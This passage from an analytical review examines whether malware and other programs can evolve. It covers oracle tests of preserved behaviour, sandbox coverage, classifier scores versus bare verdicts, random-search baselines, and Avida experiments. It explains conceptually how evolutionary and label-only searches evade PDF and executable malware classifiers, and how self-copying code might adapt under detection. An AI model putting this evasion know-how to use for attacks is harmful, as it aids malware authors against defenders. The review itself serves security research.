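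Redcode has proved less hopeless to evolve when a language model makes the changes. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used one to alter programs for Core War, which run only inside the game's simulated computer. They observe that when most mutations produce programs that don't work, a search needs some prior knowledge of where to look. For each of 294 opponents written by people, they ran 1,000 steps of evolution. On average, an evolved program beat or tied with 27.9% of all the opponents, while a program the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7%. The comparison with Avida is loose, because Ofria and colleagues' programs had to copy themselves, while the Core War programs only had to outlast a rival. Earlier researchers also evolved Redcode programs without a language model, though according to Kumar and colleagues most of their methods worked only in small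 versions of the game.

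## The test that the behaviour is kept

A program that tolerates a third of all random changes will still rarely survive ten in a row. In the malware searches that used an oracle, the oracle rejected each broken variant before the search could change it further, so damage did not build up. A short calculation on a harmless program gives a rough estimate of how much this helps.

### Ten changes to a sorting program

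Suppose a search has to make ten random changes to a program that sorts lists of numbers, and each change independently has probability q of being neutral, meaning that the program still sorts. If the search makes all ten without testing any, the program still sorts with probability q¹⁰. For q = 0.368, the average that Schulte and colleagues measured, this is about 1 in 22,000. If the search instead tests each change and discards the failures, it needs 10/q tries on average, or about 27, to make ten neutral changes.

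For q = 0.003, within the range Iliopoulos and colleagues gave for ordinary machine code, the chance of ten blind successes is about 1 in 10²⁵. The search with a test needs about 3,300 tries, which would take a little over three hours at the PDF experiment's rate of 1,000 tests an hour.

How often the search runs the test also matters. If it makes k changes at a time, tests the result, and returns to the last working version when the test fails, it needs (10/k)/qᵏ tests on average.

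| Changes between tests | Tests needed, q = 0.368 | Tests needed, q = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 37 | 560,000 |
| 5 | 300 | 8 trillion |
| 10 | 22,000 | about 10²⁵ |

The search can occasionally skip a test if the program is robust, but it has to test almost every change if the program is fragile. A check at the end, like the one that followed the 2026 Android runs, can show how many variants still work but doesn't help the search produce them.

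Real changes are not independent. If a program stores the same value in two places, deleting either copy may be harmless while deleting both breaks the program, so q can fall as changes accumulate. It can also rise, as it did in Schulte and colleagues' insertion sort. The figures are only rough, but the gap between testing and not testing is too large for any plausible correction to close.

### Whether natural selection does the same

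A defender of the evolution reading can object that death removes broken replicators in nature without a designer, and that the oracle merely stands in for death. The arithmetic is similar. Suppose a program copies itself r times, with one random change in each copy, and then stops. If each copy has a probability q of working, an average of rq copies work, and the line tends to grow when rq is greater than 1. Three copies are enough for growth if q is 0.368, but at least 334 are needed if q is 0.003.

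Many lines that grow on average still die out. With three copies each and q = 0.368, a line that starts from a single program goes extinct almost three times in four. The PDF search prevented this by storing copies. Living things have only a partial substitute, which is that many of their offspring carry no harmful mutation and can pass on the working design.

Biologists can store copies too. In another of Spiegelman's RNA experiments, described in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967), the researchers let RNA from a virus copy itself in a series of test tubes and froze samples along the way so they could later revive any stage. They used the samples to study what had happened, whereas the PDF program used its stored copies to repair the population during the search.

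A more important difference is what each experiment protects. Mills and colleagues repeatedly moved a small part of the mixture to a fresh tube of copying enzyme and raw materials. They did this after 20 minutes at first and after five by the end, so the molecules that finished copying soonest left the most descendants. The only requirement for the RNA was, in their words, "the Biblical injunction, multiply".

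After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length and was producing new molecules 15 times as fast as the original. New RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast, and each molecule needed only 17% as much RNA, which gives 2.6/0.17 ≈ 15.

Throughout the experiment, selection acted only on the molecules' ability to be copied. Random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete the copying process, so the short molecules were not just random fragments. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, a later review, reports that the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises. If the researchers had tested for infectivity after every transfer and restarted from a frozen sample whenever it was lost, they would have kept the genes,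 but copying would have been slower.

Engineers who add DNA to bacteria face the same problem. *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit* (Radde, Mortensen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much 301 pieces of engineered DNA slowed the growth of *E. coli*. Of these, 59 clearly slowed it, and none slowed it by significantly more than 45%. The paper explains the limit by "evolutionary failure", in which cells with a mutation that disables the added DNA grow faster and outnumber the rest.

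Suppose a function slows cells' growth by 30%, and one cell in 100,000 has lost it. The ratio of broken to working cells doubles about every 3.3 divisions of the broken cells, so they become the majority after about 55 divisions. If the function slows growth by much more than that, broken cells may take over before anyone has grown enough of the culture to check the DNA.

Radde and colleagues contrast engineered DNA with computer code, which has the advantage of not evolving in this way. A program that copied itself with random errors would lose that advantage. Selection would preserve whatever the program needs to spread, but its payload, the part that does the harm, might only take up time or attract attention. Copies without the payload would then spread faster.

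A payload would be less likely to be lost if losing it also damaged something the program needs. *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* describes this approach in bacteria. A gene that burdens the cell overlaps another gene, so the large deletions that most often remove the burdensome gene would damage the other one too. The overlap made the burdensome gene more stable.

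The harmful behaviour in the malware searches had no such protection. It did not help a variant look benign, and the parts that produced it could worsen the variant's score. Selection on the score alone would therefore tend to remove the behaviour, and only the oracle or a careful choice of changes preserved it. The objection is right that death also removes failures, but that does not explain how a behaviour useless for survival lasted through hundreds of changes.

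Natural selection is in one respect a better test than an oracle, because it responds to anything that affects reproduction, in the organism's real surroundings and throughout its life. An oracle compares only what its designer chose to record, usually during a few minutes in an artificial setting.

### What a valid variant has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out a general definition of a valid altered object, which can be a program, a document or an image. For a seed x and a variant x′, it has four conditions:

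- a sequence of permitted changes turns x into x′;
- x and x′ behave in the same way in every test of a chosen suite;
- x′ looks like a normal example of its kind to a person who inspects it;
- A(x′) = x′ for every preprocessing step A that the object should withstand, such as a program that strips out unused code.

The second condition relies on a suite of tests because no general method can decide whether two programs always do the same thing. For example, one program might sort every list correctly, while a copy sorts a list of n numbers correctly unless some other calculation finishes within n steps. The two are equivalent only if that calculation never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a calculation will finish. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to the tests. A variant that is valid under one suite may be invalid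 under a larger one, so a claim that a variant "kept its function" is incomplete without a description of the tests.

The suite in the PDF experiment had a single test, which compared the hosts and web addresses that a document requested. The experiment did not try to meet the last two conditions, and Pierazzi and colleagues use it to illustrate the last one. They note that the feature with the greatest influence on PDFrate's score takes an attacker little effort to exploit, but that preprocessing could easily remove it. A variant can therefore pass a perfect test of behaviour and still fail against a defender who cleans up files before classifying them.

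Keeping a program valid also complicates the search, because one change can require others, just as adding a picture to a report can mean adding an entry to the list of figures and renumbering the captions. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes in the classifier's measurements "side-effect features" and note that they can raise or lower the score. A search that calculates an ideal list of feature values may therefore produce one that no working program matches exactly. Evolutionary methods avoid part of this difficulty by changing real files and measuring the result, side effects included.

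*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a survey by Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), sets out three requirements for preserving a program's behaviour. The altered program has to follow the file format, it has to run, and it has to do the same harm as before. A file can meet one requirement and fail the next. Changing one byte of stored data usually leaves the format intact but may well crash the program, and a program that runs may no longer do anything malicious.

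Ling and colleagues consider it "almost impossible to theoretically prove" that an altered program still runs and keeps its original behaviour. Most of the attacks they reviewed are said to use only safe changes, but with limited inspection to support this. They accept a comparison of the original and altered programs' behaviour in the same sandbox as reasonable evidence. The oracles in the PDF experiment and the later Android work were meant to check that the behaviour was kept, while the oracle in the first Android study checked only that an app compiled and ran.

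### What a sandbox misses

Even an oracle that compares behaviour checks only part of it. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, ran 100,000 malware samples in an instrumented sandbox and estimated how much of each program's code ran, which was typically 10% to 40%. Running the samples for longer helped little, because 98% of the code that ran at all did so within the first two minutes.

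A program can still show new behaviour late in a run, even if it executes little new code. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Rossow and others ran samples for up to an hour. They saw 95% of the network protocols in the first five minutes, but only 23.6% of the addresses that the samples contacted. A brief test may therefore show what kind of thing a program does but miss most of the details. Küchler and colleagues also found that researchers seldom explain how long they run their samples. Some of the papers they reviewed used 30 seconds, and one used an hour.

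The consequences for a search depend on how fragile the program is. If the oracle misses a fraction m of the harmful changes, the share of accepted changes that are truly neutral is

q / (q + (1 − q)m)

A sandbox that runs 30% of the code might miss 70% of the harmful changes, if the changes fall evenly across the program and the code it doesn't run matters outside the sandbox. The table gives examples, assuming that later tests miss the same damage.

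| Neutral changes (q) | Harmful changes missed (m) | Accepted changes that are truly neutral | Chance that ten accepted changes all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 99.3% | 93% |
| 36.8% | 5% | 92% | 44% |
| 36.8% | 70% | 45% | 1 in 2,700 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 6% | 1 in 3 trillion |

A search like GAMMA, whose changes are nearly all harmless by design, can work with a poor oracle or none. But if researchers made unscreened changes to fragile machine code, most of the variants that passed would be broken, even with an oracle that caught 95% of the damage. The second and fourth rows have the same oracle, but its result is fairly informative in one and nearly useless in the other.

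These calculations may overstate the danger, because some of the code that a sandbox never runs may never run anywhere. They may also understate it, because they treat the oracle's mistakes as random, while selection tends to find those mistakes if breaking the function also improves the score.

In the example of the eight-bit string whose function is to begin with 101, and the detector that counts ones across all eight bits, the search still has to turn four ones into zeros if the oracle checks the first bit but not the third. It picks the four at random from the six unprotected ones, so it changes the third bit in two runs out of three. Leaving that one bit unchecked therefore means that most of the strings counted as successes no longer work.

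Programs may also behave differently from one run to the next. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, studied 7.6 million records of program behaviour that an antivirus company collected from 5.4 million ordinary computers. The number of actions a program performed varied six times as much between computers for malware as for benign software, and the number of files it created varied 15 times as much.

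Some of this comes from differences between the machines. One worm showed a conspicuous burst of activity only when it ran without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows. A sandbox with the wrong set-up would never record that activity, so an oracle could not check whether a change had destroyed it. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) points out that some malware also stops its harmful behaviour when it detects a sandbox. A variant that does this looks broken to an oracle that compares behaviour, but it will pass an oracle that checks only whether the program runs.

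More runs on more machines would improve the test. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that the file names recorded on three computers covered 90% of a sample's executions on average, and that using more than four computers added little. The ten runs of each PDF seed were on identical virtual machines, so they could show chance variation but not variation between environments.

### Two checks on altered programs

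Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, which makes even a careful test hard to interpret. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) ran malware several times in a sandbox before and after altering it with a non-evolutionary method. The altered programs kept their original behaviour in 89% of cases.

Some of the other 11% may have failed by chance, not because the changes broke them. If an unaltered program matched its own earlier record only 95% of the time, as the PDF seeds did on average, chance would account for about five of those 11 points. The PDF figure can't be used to correct the result, because it comes from different malware and a different kind of record. An experimenter could measure the correction needed by repeating the whole comparison on unaltered copies and reporting how often they fail it.

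*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier methods for altering malicious Android apps, most of which did not use evolutionary search. Many of the original studies relied on what the paper calls smoke tests, which check that an app installs and perhaps that it starts. Two checked only that the altered app could be rebuilt as a package. None of the ten compared full traces of an app's calls to the system before and after the changes.

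Starting without a crash is weak evidence that an altered app has kept its behaviour, because the harmful part often works in the background and shows nothing on the screen. Scano and colleagues conclude that smoke tests lead researchers to overestimate their success rates significantly. They rate the share of altered apps that kept their behaviour as low for three of the ten methods, medium for two and high for five. The five methods rated high changed only a few parts of each app. But four of them had no public code, so Scano and colleagues probably based those four ratings on what they expected rather than on a new test.

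One of the methods with a low rating came from Pierazzi and colleagues, who had set out the conditions for a valid variant. They only added code that was designed never to run, and argued that this kept the original behaviour. According to the audit, the additions brought in large amounts of supporting code, and the resulting apps were often malformed or did not work. The argument may have been sound for an ideal addition, but it did not cover the errors introduced by building real apps.

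Scano and colleagues stood to benefit from this result because their paper promotes a competing method, and their low, medium and high ratings are coarse. But the gap they identify can be confirmed in the original studies, most of which did not test for lost behaviour. The audit also weakens the case for trusting changes because they were designed to be harmless. GAMMA adds material to Windows programs in a different and probably simpler way, so the Android failures do not show that its variants were broken, but they are a good reason to run a sample of those variants to check that they still work.

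### How far to trust the success rates

A reported evasion rate usually counts the files that a classifier passed. The share of files that both pass and still work may be much lower, and it can't be calculated from just the evasion rate and the overall share that still work. If 50% of variants evade the classifier and 60% still work, anywhere from 10% to 50% could do both. The figure could be near the low end, because removing the harmful part of a file may be a good way to make the file look harmless. Researchers therefore have to test whether the variants that evaded the classifier still work.

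By this standard the PDF result is among the most trustworthy. A document could hardly produce the right network requests by accident, since it first had to take control of the PDF reader. The result gives less evidence about what the malware would have done later, because the requested download never arrived.

AIMED's sandbox runs give its results similar support in principle, though this check is only as good as the behaviour it compares. GAMMA's rates depend on the argument that its changes preserve behaviour by construction, which seems plausible but needs a sample of test runs to confirm it. The highest rates in the 2026 Android study probably overstate what evolved, since some runs may have ended with apps that had lost their harmful behaviour. The rates for MDEA and the Bagle worm are best treated as upper limits because behaviour was not tested.

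Most of these weaknesses make software look more evolvable than it is. The easiest way for a search to reach a low score may be to lose the function, and an oracle that misses broken variants counts that loss as an adaptation. Overly strict oracles make software look less evolvable, but a search can make up for that by running longer, as the PDF search did. So unless the researchers compared the behaviour of the successful variants with that of the seeds, a high success rate isn't good evidence that files can change their appearance and still work.

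## The score that guides the search

The classifier's graded score determines which of the variants that the oracle accepts leave the most descendants, so small gains can add up. If the classifier outputs only "malicious" or "benign", every flagged variant gets the same score, including one that needs only one more change to pass.

### The toy with and without a score

Suppose the detector in the bit-string toy reports only whether a string passes, not the share of ones in its last five bits. A search that keeps only improvements will never leave the seed, because the seed needs three useful flips and no single flip changes the result. A search that keeps every flip that preserves the opening 101 can still drift to a passing string. It takes 8.3 tries on average, compared with 6.3 when the score is available.

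Hiding the score makes so little difference because half of all strings that begin with 101 pass. Hiding it matters far more when passing strings are rare. The table adds a stricter detector, which accepts only strings whose scored bits are all zeros, and a longer string with 20 scored bits. Each search starts with all the scored bits set to one.

| Scored bits | Ones allowed | Working strings that pass | Average tries with the score | Average tries with pass or fail only |
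|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | two | 1 in 2 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 5 | none | 1 in 32 | 18 | 68 |
| 20 | nine | 2 in 5 | 18 | 32 |
| 20 | none | 1 in a million | 83 | 1.3 million |

In the last row, a search with the score turns ones into zeros and never turns a zero back into a one. A drifting search can flip either, and the closer it gets to all zeros, the more likely its next flip is to create a one.

Theorists have studied both extremes. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes OneMax, where a string's fitness is the number of ones it contains, and Needle, where every string has a fitness of zero except the string of all ones. The time a simple evolutionary algorithm takes to solve OneMax grows roughly as n log n for a string of n bits. For Needle, *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites an average of about 1.6 × 2ⁿ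 steps, which is about 2 × 10³⁰ for 100 bits. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) notes that searching on Needle is equivalent to searching without selection.

A malware search needs its score more when evasive files are rarer among the working files that random changes produce. Researchers cannot calculate that rarity from the classifier's accuracy, so they have to run the search without the score to measure it.

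### The proposal to hide the score

Xu and colleagues relied heavily on classifier scores to guide their PDF search, and wrote that a lack of accurate scores "may make our approach infeasible". A classifier's operator could hide the scores, add random noise to them, or take each score from a different model trained on different features.

They also doubted that hiding the score would be enough. An attacker who can guess what kind of features a classifier uses may be able to train a similar one and search against that. The public version of PDFrate that they attacked was such a copy. Files that evolved against Hidost also passed PDFrate for most seeds, so an attacker would not always need a close copy. Hiding the score makes a search harder to direct, but it doesn't make the features any harder to change.

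Researchers still often assume that an attacker can see the detector's score. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), for example, tests detectors with a search that receives the confidence score of each altered program.

### A graded signal from yes-or-no answers

Dang and colleagues tested the proposal on the same 500 seeds. They modified PDFrate and Hidost to return only "accept" or "reject". Their search, EvadeHC, used a sandbox test and random changes to the file's objects, as in the original experiment. It used no information about the classifiers' features or training data.

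EvadeHC computed its own score for each file by making further random changes to estimate whether the file was likely to get past the detector before the changes broke it. It then kept the most promising files and repeated the process. It found an evasive variant for every seed against both detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Three to six rounds were usually enough for PDFrate, though a few seeds took up to 19. For Hidost, 95% of the seeds took 11 rounds or fewer, and none took more than 13.

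EvadeHC did better than Xu and colleagues' method in tests with stricter detectors, although only the older method had access to the classifier's score. Dang and colleagues suggest that EvadeHC's signal was more informative because it combined the detector's answers with the oracle's. PDFrate's score doesn't measure how close a file is to breaking, so Xu and colleagues' search ranks two variants that both score 0.6 equally, even if one would survive many more changes than the other.

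Searches against image classifiers can also work without a score. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) used an evolutionary method that received only the label a classifier gave to each image. On images that were difficult for earlier label-only methods, it fooled the classifier with smaller alterations than those methods needed. The size of an alteration is a graded quantity that the search can measure without the classifier.

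Hiding the score therefore did not stop the search, which counts against the prediction that a search fails without one. But EvadeHC still followed a score rather than bare verdicts, because its designers devised one to replace the one that was hidden. If anything, they contributed more to the search than the designers of the original experiment did.

### Random search on the same seeds

Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with random search, so their results cannot show how much selection contributed. Dang and colleagues did, using a random search that started from the seed, made a long sequence of random changes, and checked whether any file along the way both worked and passed. If none did, it returned to the seed and tried a new sequence, without using any results from the earlier ones.

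This search also found an evasive variant for all 500 seeds against both detectors. It needed an average of 1,048 sequences for PDFrate and about 1,550 for Hidost. EvadeHC usually needed 60 to 120 sequences for PDFrate and never more than 260 for Hidost.

The paper's largest figure is that EvadeHC needed up to 450 times fewer detector queries than random search. That comparison is with a naive version that checked every file in a sequence. A second version made the same kind of random sequences but checked them more economically, and it is the better baseline for measuring selection. Against PDFrate it typically used two to four times as many detector queries as EvadeHC and six to ten times as many sandbox tests. The average times to evade Hidost separate the two effects:

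| Method | Average time per seed |
|---|---|
| Random search, checking every file | 6.7 hours |
| Random search, checking economically | 40 minutes |
| EvadeHC | 5 minutes |

Reducing the computation spent on checking made the search ten times faster, and selection made it another eight times faster. Selection did not raise the success rate, which was already 100%. This strongly supports the detector reading, at least for these two classifiers at their normal settings.

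Random search could succeed partly because the files tolerated many changes. For one seed, a random sequence typically broke the file after about 42 changes and got it past Hidost after about 60. If each change was equally risky, only about 2% of changes broke the file. Because the file usually broke first, random search succeeded only when an unusual sequence got it past the detector before breaking it.

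### Stricter detectors

The result was different when Dang and colleagues lowered the detectors' thresholds, so that a file had to look more harmless to pass. They also limited each search to 2,500 detector queries per seed. For comparison, they ran Xu and colleagues' method without reusing earlier solutions, so that every seed was an independent trial. The table shows the share of seeds for which each search succeeded.

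| Detector | Normal threshold | Stricter threshold | Random search | 2016 evolutionary search, with scores | EvadeHC, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 0.5 | 0.45 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate | 0.5 | 0.35 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost | 0 | −0.75 | 8% | 50% | 62% |

This comparison with random search is probably the best available evidence that selection matters in these experiments. The 2016 method succeeded with six times as many seeds against the stricter Hidost, even though the limit on detector queries, if anything, favoured random search. Random search used only one query for each sequence of 50 to 80 changes, so it could make more than 100,000 changes per seed, while the 2016 method could examine about 2,400 variants.

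The pattern matches the toy model. When passing files are fairly common, drift finds them and selection only saves time. When they are rare, a search without selection mostly fails. Unselected changes therefore do nearly as well as selected ones against a weak detector but not against a somewhat stricter one, even when both detectors measure the same features.

Selection also needs a score that can change in small steps. Dang and colleagues describe an abstract case in which EvadeHC would do no better than random search. There, each change either has no effect or flips a verdict, so all the flagged files that still work are equally likely to lead to an evasive one, and selection can't favor the more promising files, as on the flat part of Needle. PDFrate's score was more useful for selection, because random changes moved it by varying amounts and the gains could add up.

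### Few other fair comparisons

A fair test of selection would give an evolutionary search and a random search the same files, the same permitted changes and the same budget. Few studies come close to this. AIMED improved on the random changes used by its predecessor, ARMED, which also tested its files in a sandbox, according to Ling and colleagues. AIMED saved up to half the time, so selection at most doubled the speed.

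In the 2026 Android study, only the evolved variants could accumulate changes, so its results combine the effect of selection with the effect of making more changes. A better control would have been variants that accumulated the same number of random changes, with the same test of function along the way.

The comparison between scores and verdicts is more useful here than GAMMA's control with random bytes, which tested the added content, not selection. With 500 queries and a moderate penalty for size, Demetrio and colleagues reduced the decision-tree classifier's detection rate to 22% using scores and 21% using verdicts alone. The search added an average of 643 KB to the files with scores and 830 KB with verdicts alone, so for this kind of change the score helped more to limit file size than to evade the classifier.

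Murali and Velayutham (2022), in *Adapting Novelty towards Generating Antigens for Antivirus systems*, left the detector out of the fitness function. They instead rewarded variants of an old virus for differing from one another and from the original. Of the more than 60 antivirus scanners they used, 20 detected the original, but almost none detected the variants evolved by the 250th generation. The search evidently needed no information about the scanners. But the study had no random control, so the same number of generations without selection might have produced the same result. The researchers also assumed their changes were safe and did not report testing each variant's behaviour.

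### Fitting one score too closely

In reinforcement learning, training on one classifier's score can produce changes that work poorly against other detectors. Košťál and Jureček describe a system called AMG, whose trained version evaded the classifier it had trained against 53.84% of the time. Against commercial antivirus products, it averaged 2.31%, compared with 11.65% for a version that chose its changes at random.

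Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, found the same pattern. They tested five systems against leading antivirus products that none of the systems had targeted, and the random version of AMG evaded detection more often than the other four, including the trained version. Both versions of AMG stopped changing a file once the target classifier classified it as benign, or after 50 changes. The random version may have made more changes before it succeeded, and so produced files that looked less familiar to other products too.

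These systems learned rather than evolved, but a graded score had a similar effect in the PDF experiment. There, files that evolved to evade PDFrate almost never evaded Hidost.

### When the verdict is deletion

In the laboratory, a flagged variant costs a little computing time. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for security systems, where a flagged attempt may lead to a suspended account or a blocked address. They propose counting the cost of a search as

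cost = Q · c + F · p

where Q is the number of queries, c is the small cost of each one, F is the number that the system flags and p is the much larger penalty for being flagged. In their tests on image classifiers, the system flagged at least half the queries made by existing verdict-only methods. Redesigned methods reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but one of them needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries in return. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

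A program that copied itself with random errors would face a harsher version of this problem, because it would receive no score and a detector would often delete the copies it flagged. The PDF search depended on flagged files having offspring. Each run ended when it found an evasive variant, so every ancestor of that variant was a file the classifier had flagged. If the classifier had deleted each file it flagged, it would have deleted the seed, and there would have been no second generation.

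The laboratory searches also used information from failed attempts. Xu and colleagues stored the best sequence of changes even from unsuccessful runs, and EvadeHC used rejected files to decide where to search next. In a population of self-copying programs, a deleted copy passes nothing on, so anything the population gains from experience, including from deletions, must be present in the surviving copies.

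### Survival as a score

Survival can still provide a graded signal if some copies of a program survive and others do not. Suppose that the toy strings copy themselves and that each copy is tested by one detector, chosen at random from a large number. Every detector scores a string by the share of ones in its last five bits and deletes it if the score reaches the detector's threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a string that scores 0.8 has a 20% chance of surviving, and one that scores 0.6 has a 40% chance. Although the score is never reported, the share of a string's copies that survive is, on average, one minus its score.

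Selection here doesn't require anyone to calculate a fitness or rank the strings. If each survivor makes five copies, an average of one copy of a 0.8 string survives, so the number of 0.8 strings holds steady. An average of two copies of a 0.6 string survive, so the number of 0.6 strings doubles every generation. After ten generations, a single 0.6 string among a thousand 0.8 strings will have about as many descendants as all the others combined, unless its line dies out early, which happens about one time in nine.

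This signal is much noisier than a laboratory score. Suppose a string has 100 scored bits, half of them ones, and each survivor makes two copies. A useful flip lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.49 and raises the chance of survival from 50% to 51%. A laboratory search would detect that improvement in one query. In the self-copying population, a line descended from one improved survivor has only about a 1 in 13 chance of lasting. If it lasts, it needs about 350 generations to grow from one string in a thousand to being as common as the original type. The population has to be large enough for the same improvement to arise many times, and it has to withstand its losses, which in the five-bit example are 4,000 copies per generation for every thousand survivors.

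Programs can also differ in how long they survive. *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024) reports on programs that evolved to be the last one running in a game arena. In a population of self-copying programs, one that lasted longer before deletion could make more copies, even if every detector eventually caught it.

The signal disappears if the detectors are all alike and act at once. If every threshold is 0.5, the detectors always delete both strings that score 0.8 and strings that score 0.6, so a population of either cannot improve. Even if the thresholds were spread out, every detector would delete the toy's original seed, which scores 1.0. A self-copying population could start to adapt only from a string that some detectors already missed.

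## Whether anything new evolved

Iliopoulos and colleagues distinguished variation in appearance from variation in function, and argued that only variation in function can lead to the kind of complexity that evolution has produced in living things. If they are right, most of the malware searches would not have produced such complexity however long they ran, because their designers had ruled out changes in function.

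### Why function might matter more

According to this argument, mutations constantly vary how biological viruses use their surroundings, and a lineage keeps the mutations that work. A computer virus that only disguises its copies produces no such variation. If its copies behaved differently from one another, some might survive a defence that responds to behaviour and become the starting point for further change.

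Iliopoulos and colleagues used the eye to explain how far such change could go. Living species still have light-sensitive spots, pigmented hollows and many other simple eyes, which suggest that the vertebrate eye evolved through a series of small changes. By analogy, they expected a program to develop complex behaviour that nobody had planned if it could pick up small new functions and the useful ones spread. This would take large populations, plenty of neutral changes, and simple functions that a mutation could produce. They also thought evolution might mostly make such programs harmless.

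An example from Iliopoulos and colleagues counts against their own claim that a change in appearance can't help a copy to reproduce. They describe a virus that random damage had altered in a nonessential place. The damaged copy replicated as before, and most scanners missed it. They present this as functional variation, although the copy's advantage came from its appearance and not from any change in its ability to replicate.

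Changes in appearance probably rarely lead to new abilities, but they can sometimes make new abilities possible later. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) borrows an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The first animal with a segmented body may have had no new abilities, but segments later made new ways of moving possible.

### What the oracles allowed

The PDF oracle would have rejected a document that had gained a new kind of network activity, just as it rejected broken ones. New behaviour that involved no network requests could have passed, but the search could change only whole objects, so it had little means of producing such behaviour.

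GAMMA could not produce new functions because the material it added never ran. MDEA could have changed what its files did, and nobody tested their behaviour, but random damage is much more likely to remove a function than to add one.

The Android grid and one of the fitness functions in the 2026 Android study did favour unusual behaviour, but a measure of difference doesn't show whether a variant gained or lost an ability. Neither study reports a variant with a useful ability that its seed lacked.

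The lack of new functions in the malware experiments is therefore weak evidence that software cannot evolve them. Most of the experiments would have prevented or discarded a new function, and the others had no good way to detect one.

### New worms or new settings

The Bagle study is the hardest case to judge. A worm that stops working on a different date has changed its behaviour, so it meets the definition of evolution that Noreen and colleagues used. But resetting an alarm clock from six to seven also changes its behaviour, without giving it a new function.

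Taylor offers a finer scale, adapted from work by Banzhaf and others. It measures novelty against a description of what the members of a system can be like:

- exploratory novelty fits the existing description, for example when evolution recombines existing components or changes the value of a setting;
- expansive novelty requires a change to the description but no new concepts, as when a creature walks in a world where all the others slither;
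- transformational novelty requires a new concept, such as flight in a world where everything moves along the ground.

In the Bagle study, the description consisted of 14 attributes and a library of their values, so the search could produce only exploratory novelty. Taylor quotes the biologist Conrad Waddington, who wrote in 1969 that open-ended evolution needs more than mutations that "merely insert new parameters into existing programmes".

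Researchers disagree about whether exploratory novelty counts towards open-endedness. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) follows Banzhaf and his co-authors, who regard it as a normal property of any changing system and do not count it. Taylor does, because a space of combinations can be finite and still be far too large for evolution to exhaust. The Bagle library may well have defined such a space, but the fitness function rewarded only resemblance to known worms, so it drew the search towards a few combinations that programmers had already written.

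The matches with held-out variants are the main evidence for interpreting the results as evolution. They are less surprising than they sound, because Noreen and colleagues included in the library every value that the Bagle family could use. Suppose each attribute has five possible values, and a held-out variant shares all but two of its values with the variants that guided the search. Once the search has found the shared values, choosing the other two at random will complete the match one time in 25.

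A match also shows only that the search rediscovered an existing worm. Nobody ran the offspring that matched no known worm, so the study could not confirm that any of them was a new worm that worked.

Averaging the separate matches was a further limit, because a good value for one attribute added the same amount to the score whatever the other 13 were. Taylor thinks new abilities can arise where the parts of a system interact, so that the combination does something no part does alone. The Bagle score could reward such a combination only if a known worm already had it.

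### A function built from simpler ones

Iliopoulos and colleagues based their confidence in gradual change partly on an experiment in Avida, the simulated world of self-copying programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started with programs that could only copy themselves. They wanted to know whether the descendants would evolve EQU, a logical function that compares two 32-bit strings and returns a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

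An Avida program is a sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Only one of these, nand, is a logical operation. It returns 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU needs at least five uses of nand, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Here is one way to combine the five, using the inputs X = 1100 and Y = 1010.

| Step | Inputs to nand | Result | What the result amounts to |
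|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | 0111 | NAND |
| 2 | X and the result of step 1 | 1011 | OR_N: Y, or the opposite of X |
| 3 | Y and the result of step 1 | 1101 | OR_N: X, or the opposite of Y |
| 4 | The results of steps 2 and 3 | 0110 | XOR: a 1 wherever X and Y differ |
| 5 | The result of step 4, twice | 1001 | EQU |

Each intermediate result is itself a logical function. In the main version of the experiment, a program that performed any of these functions received extra energy, which let it run and reproduce faster. The reward doubled the energy supply for the simplest functions and multiplied it by 32 for EQU. Rewards for different functions multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine received 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none.

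Each population held up to 3,600 programs and evolved for about 16,000 generations, counted at the rate the ancestor reproduced. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

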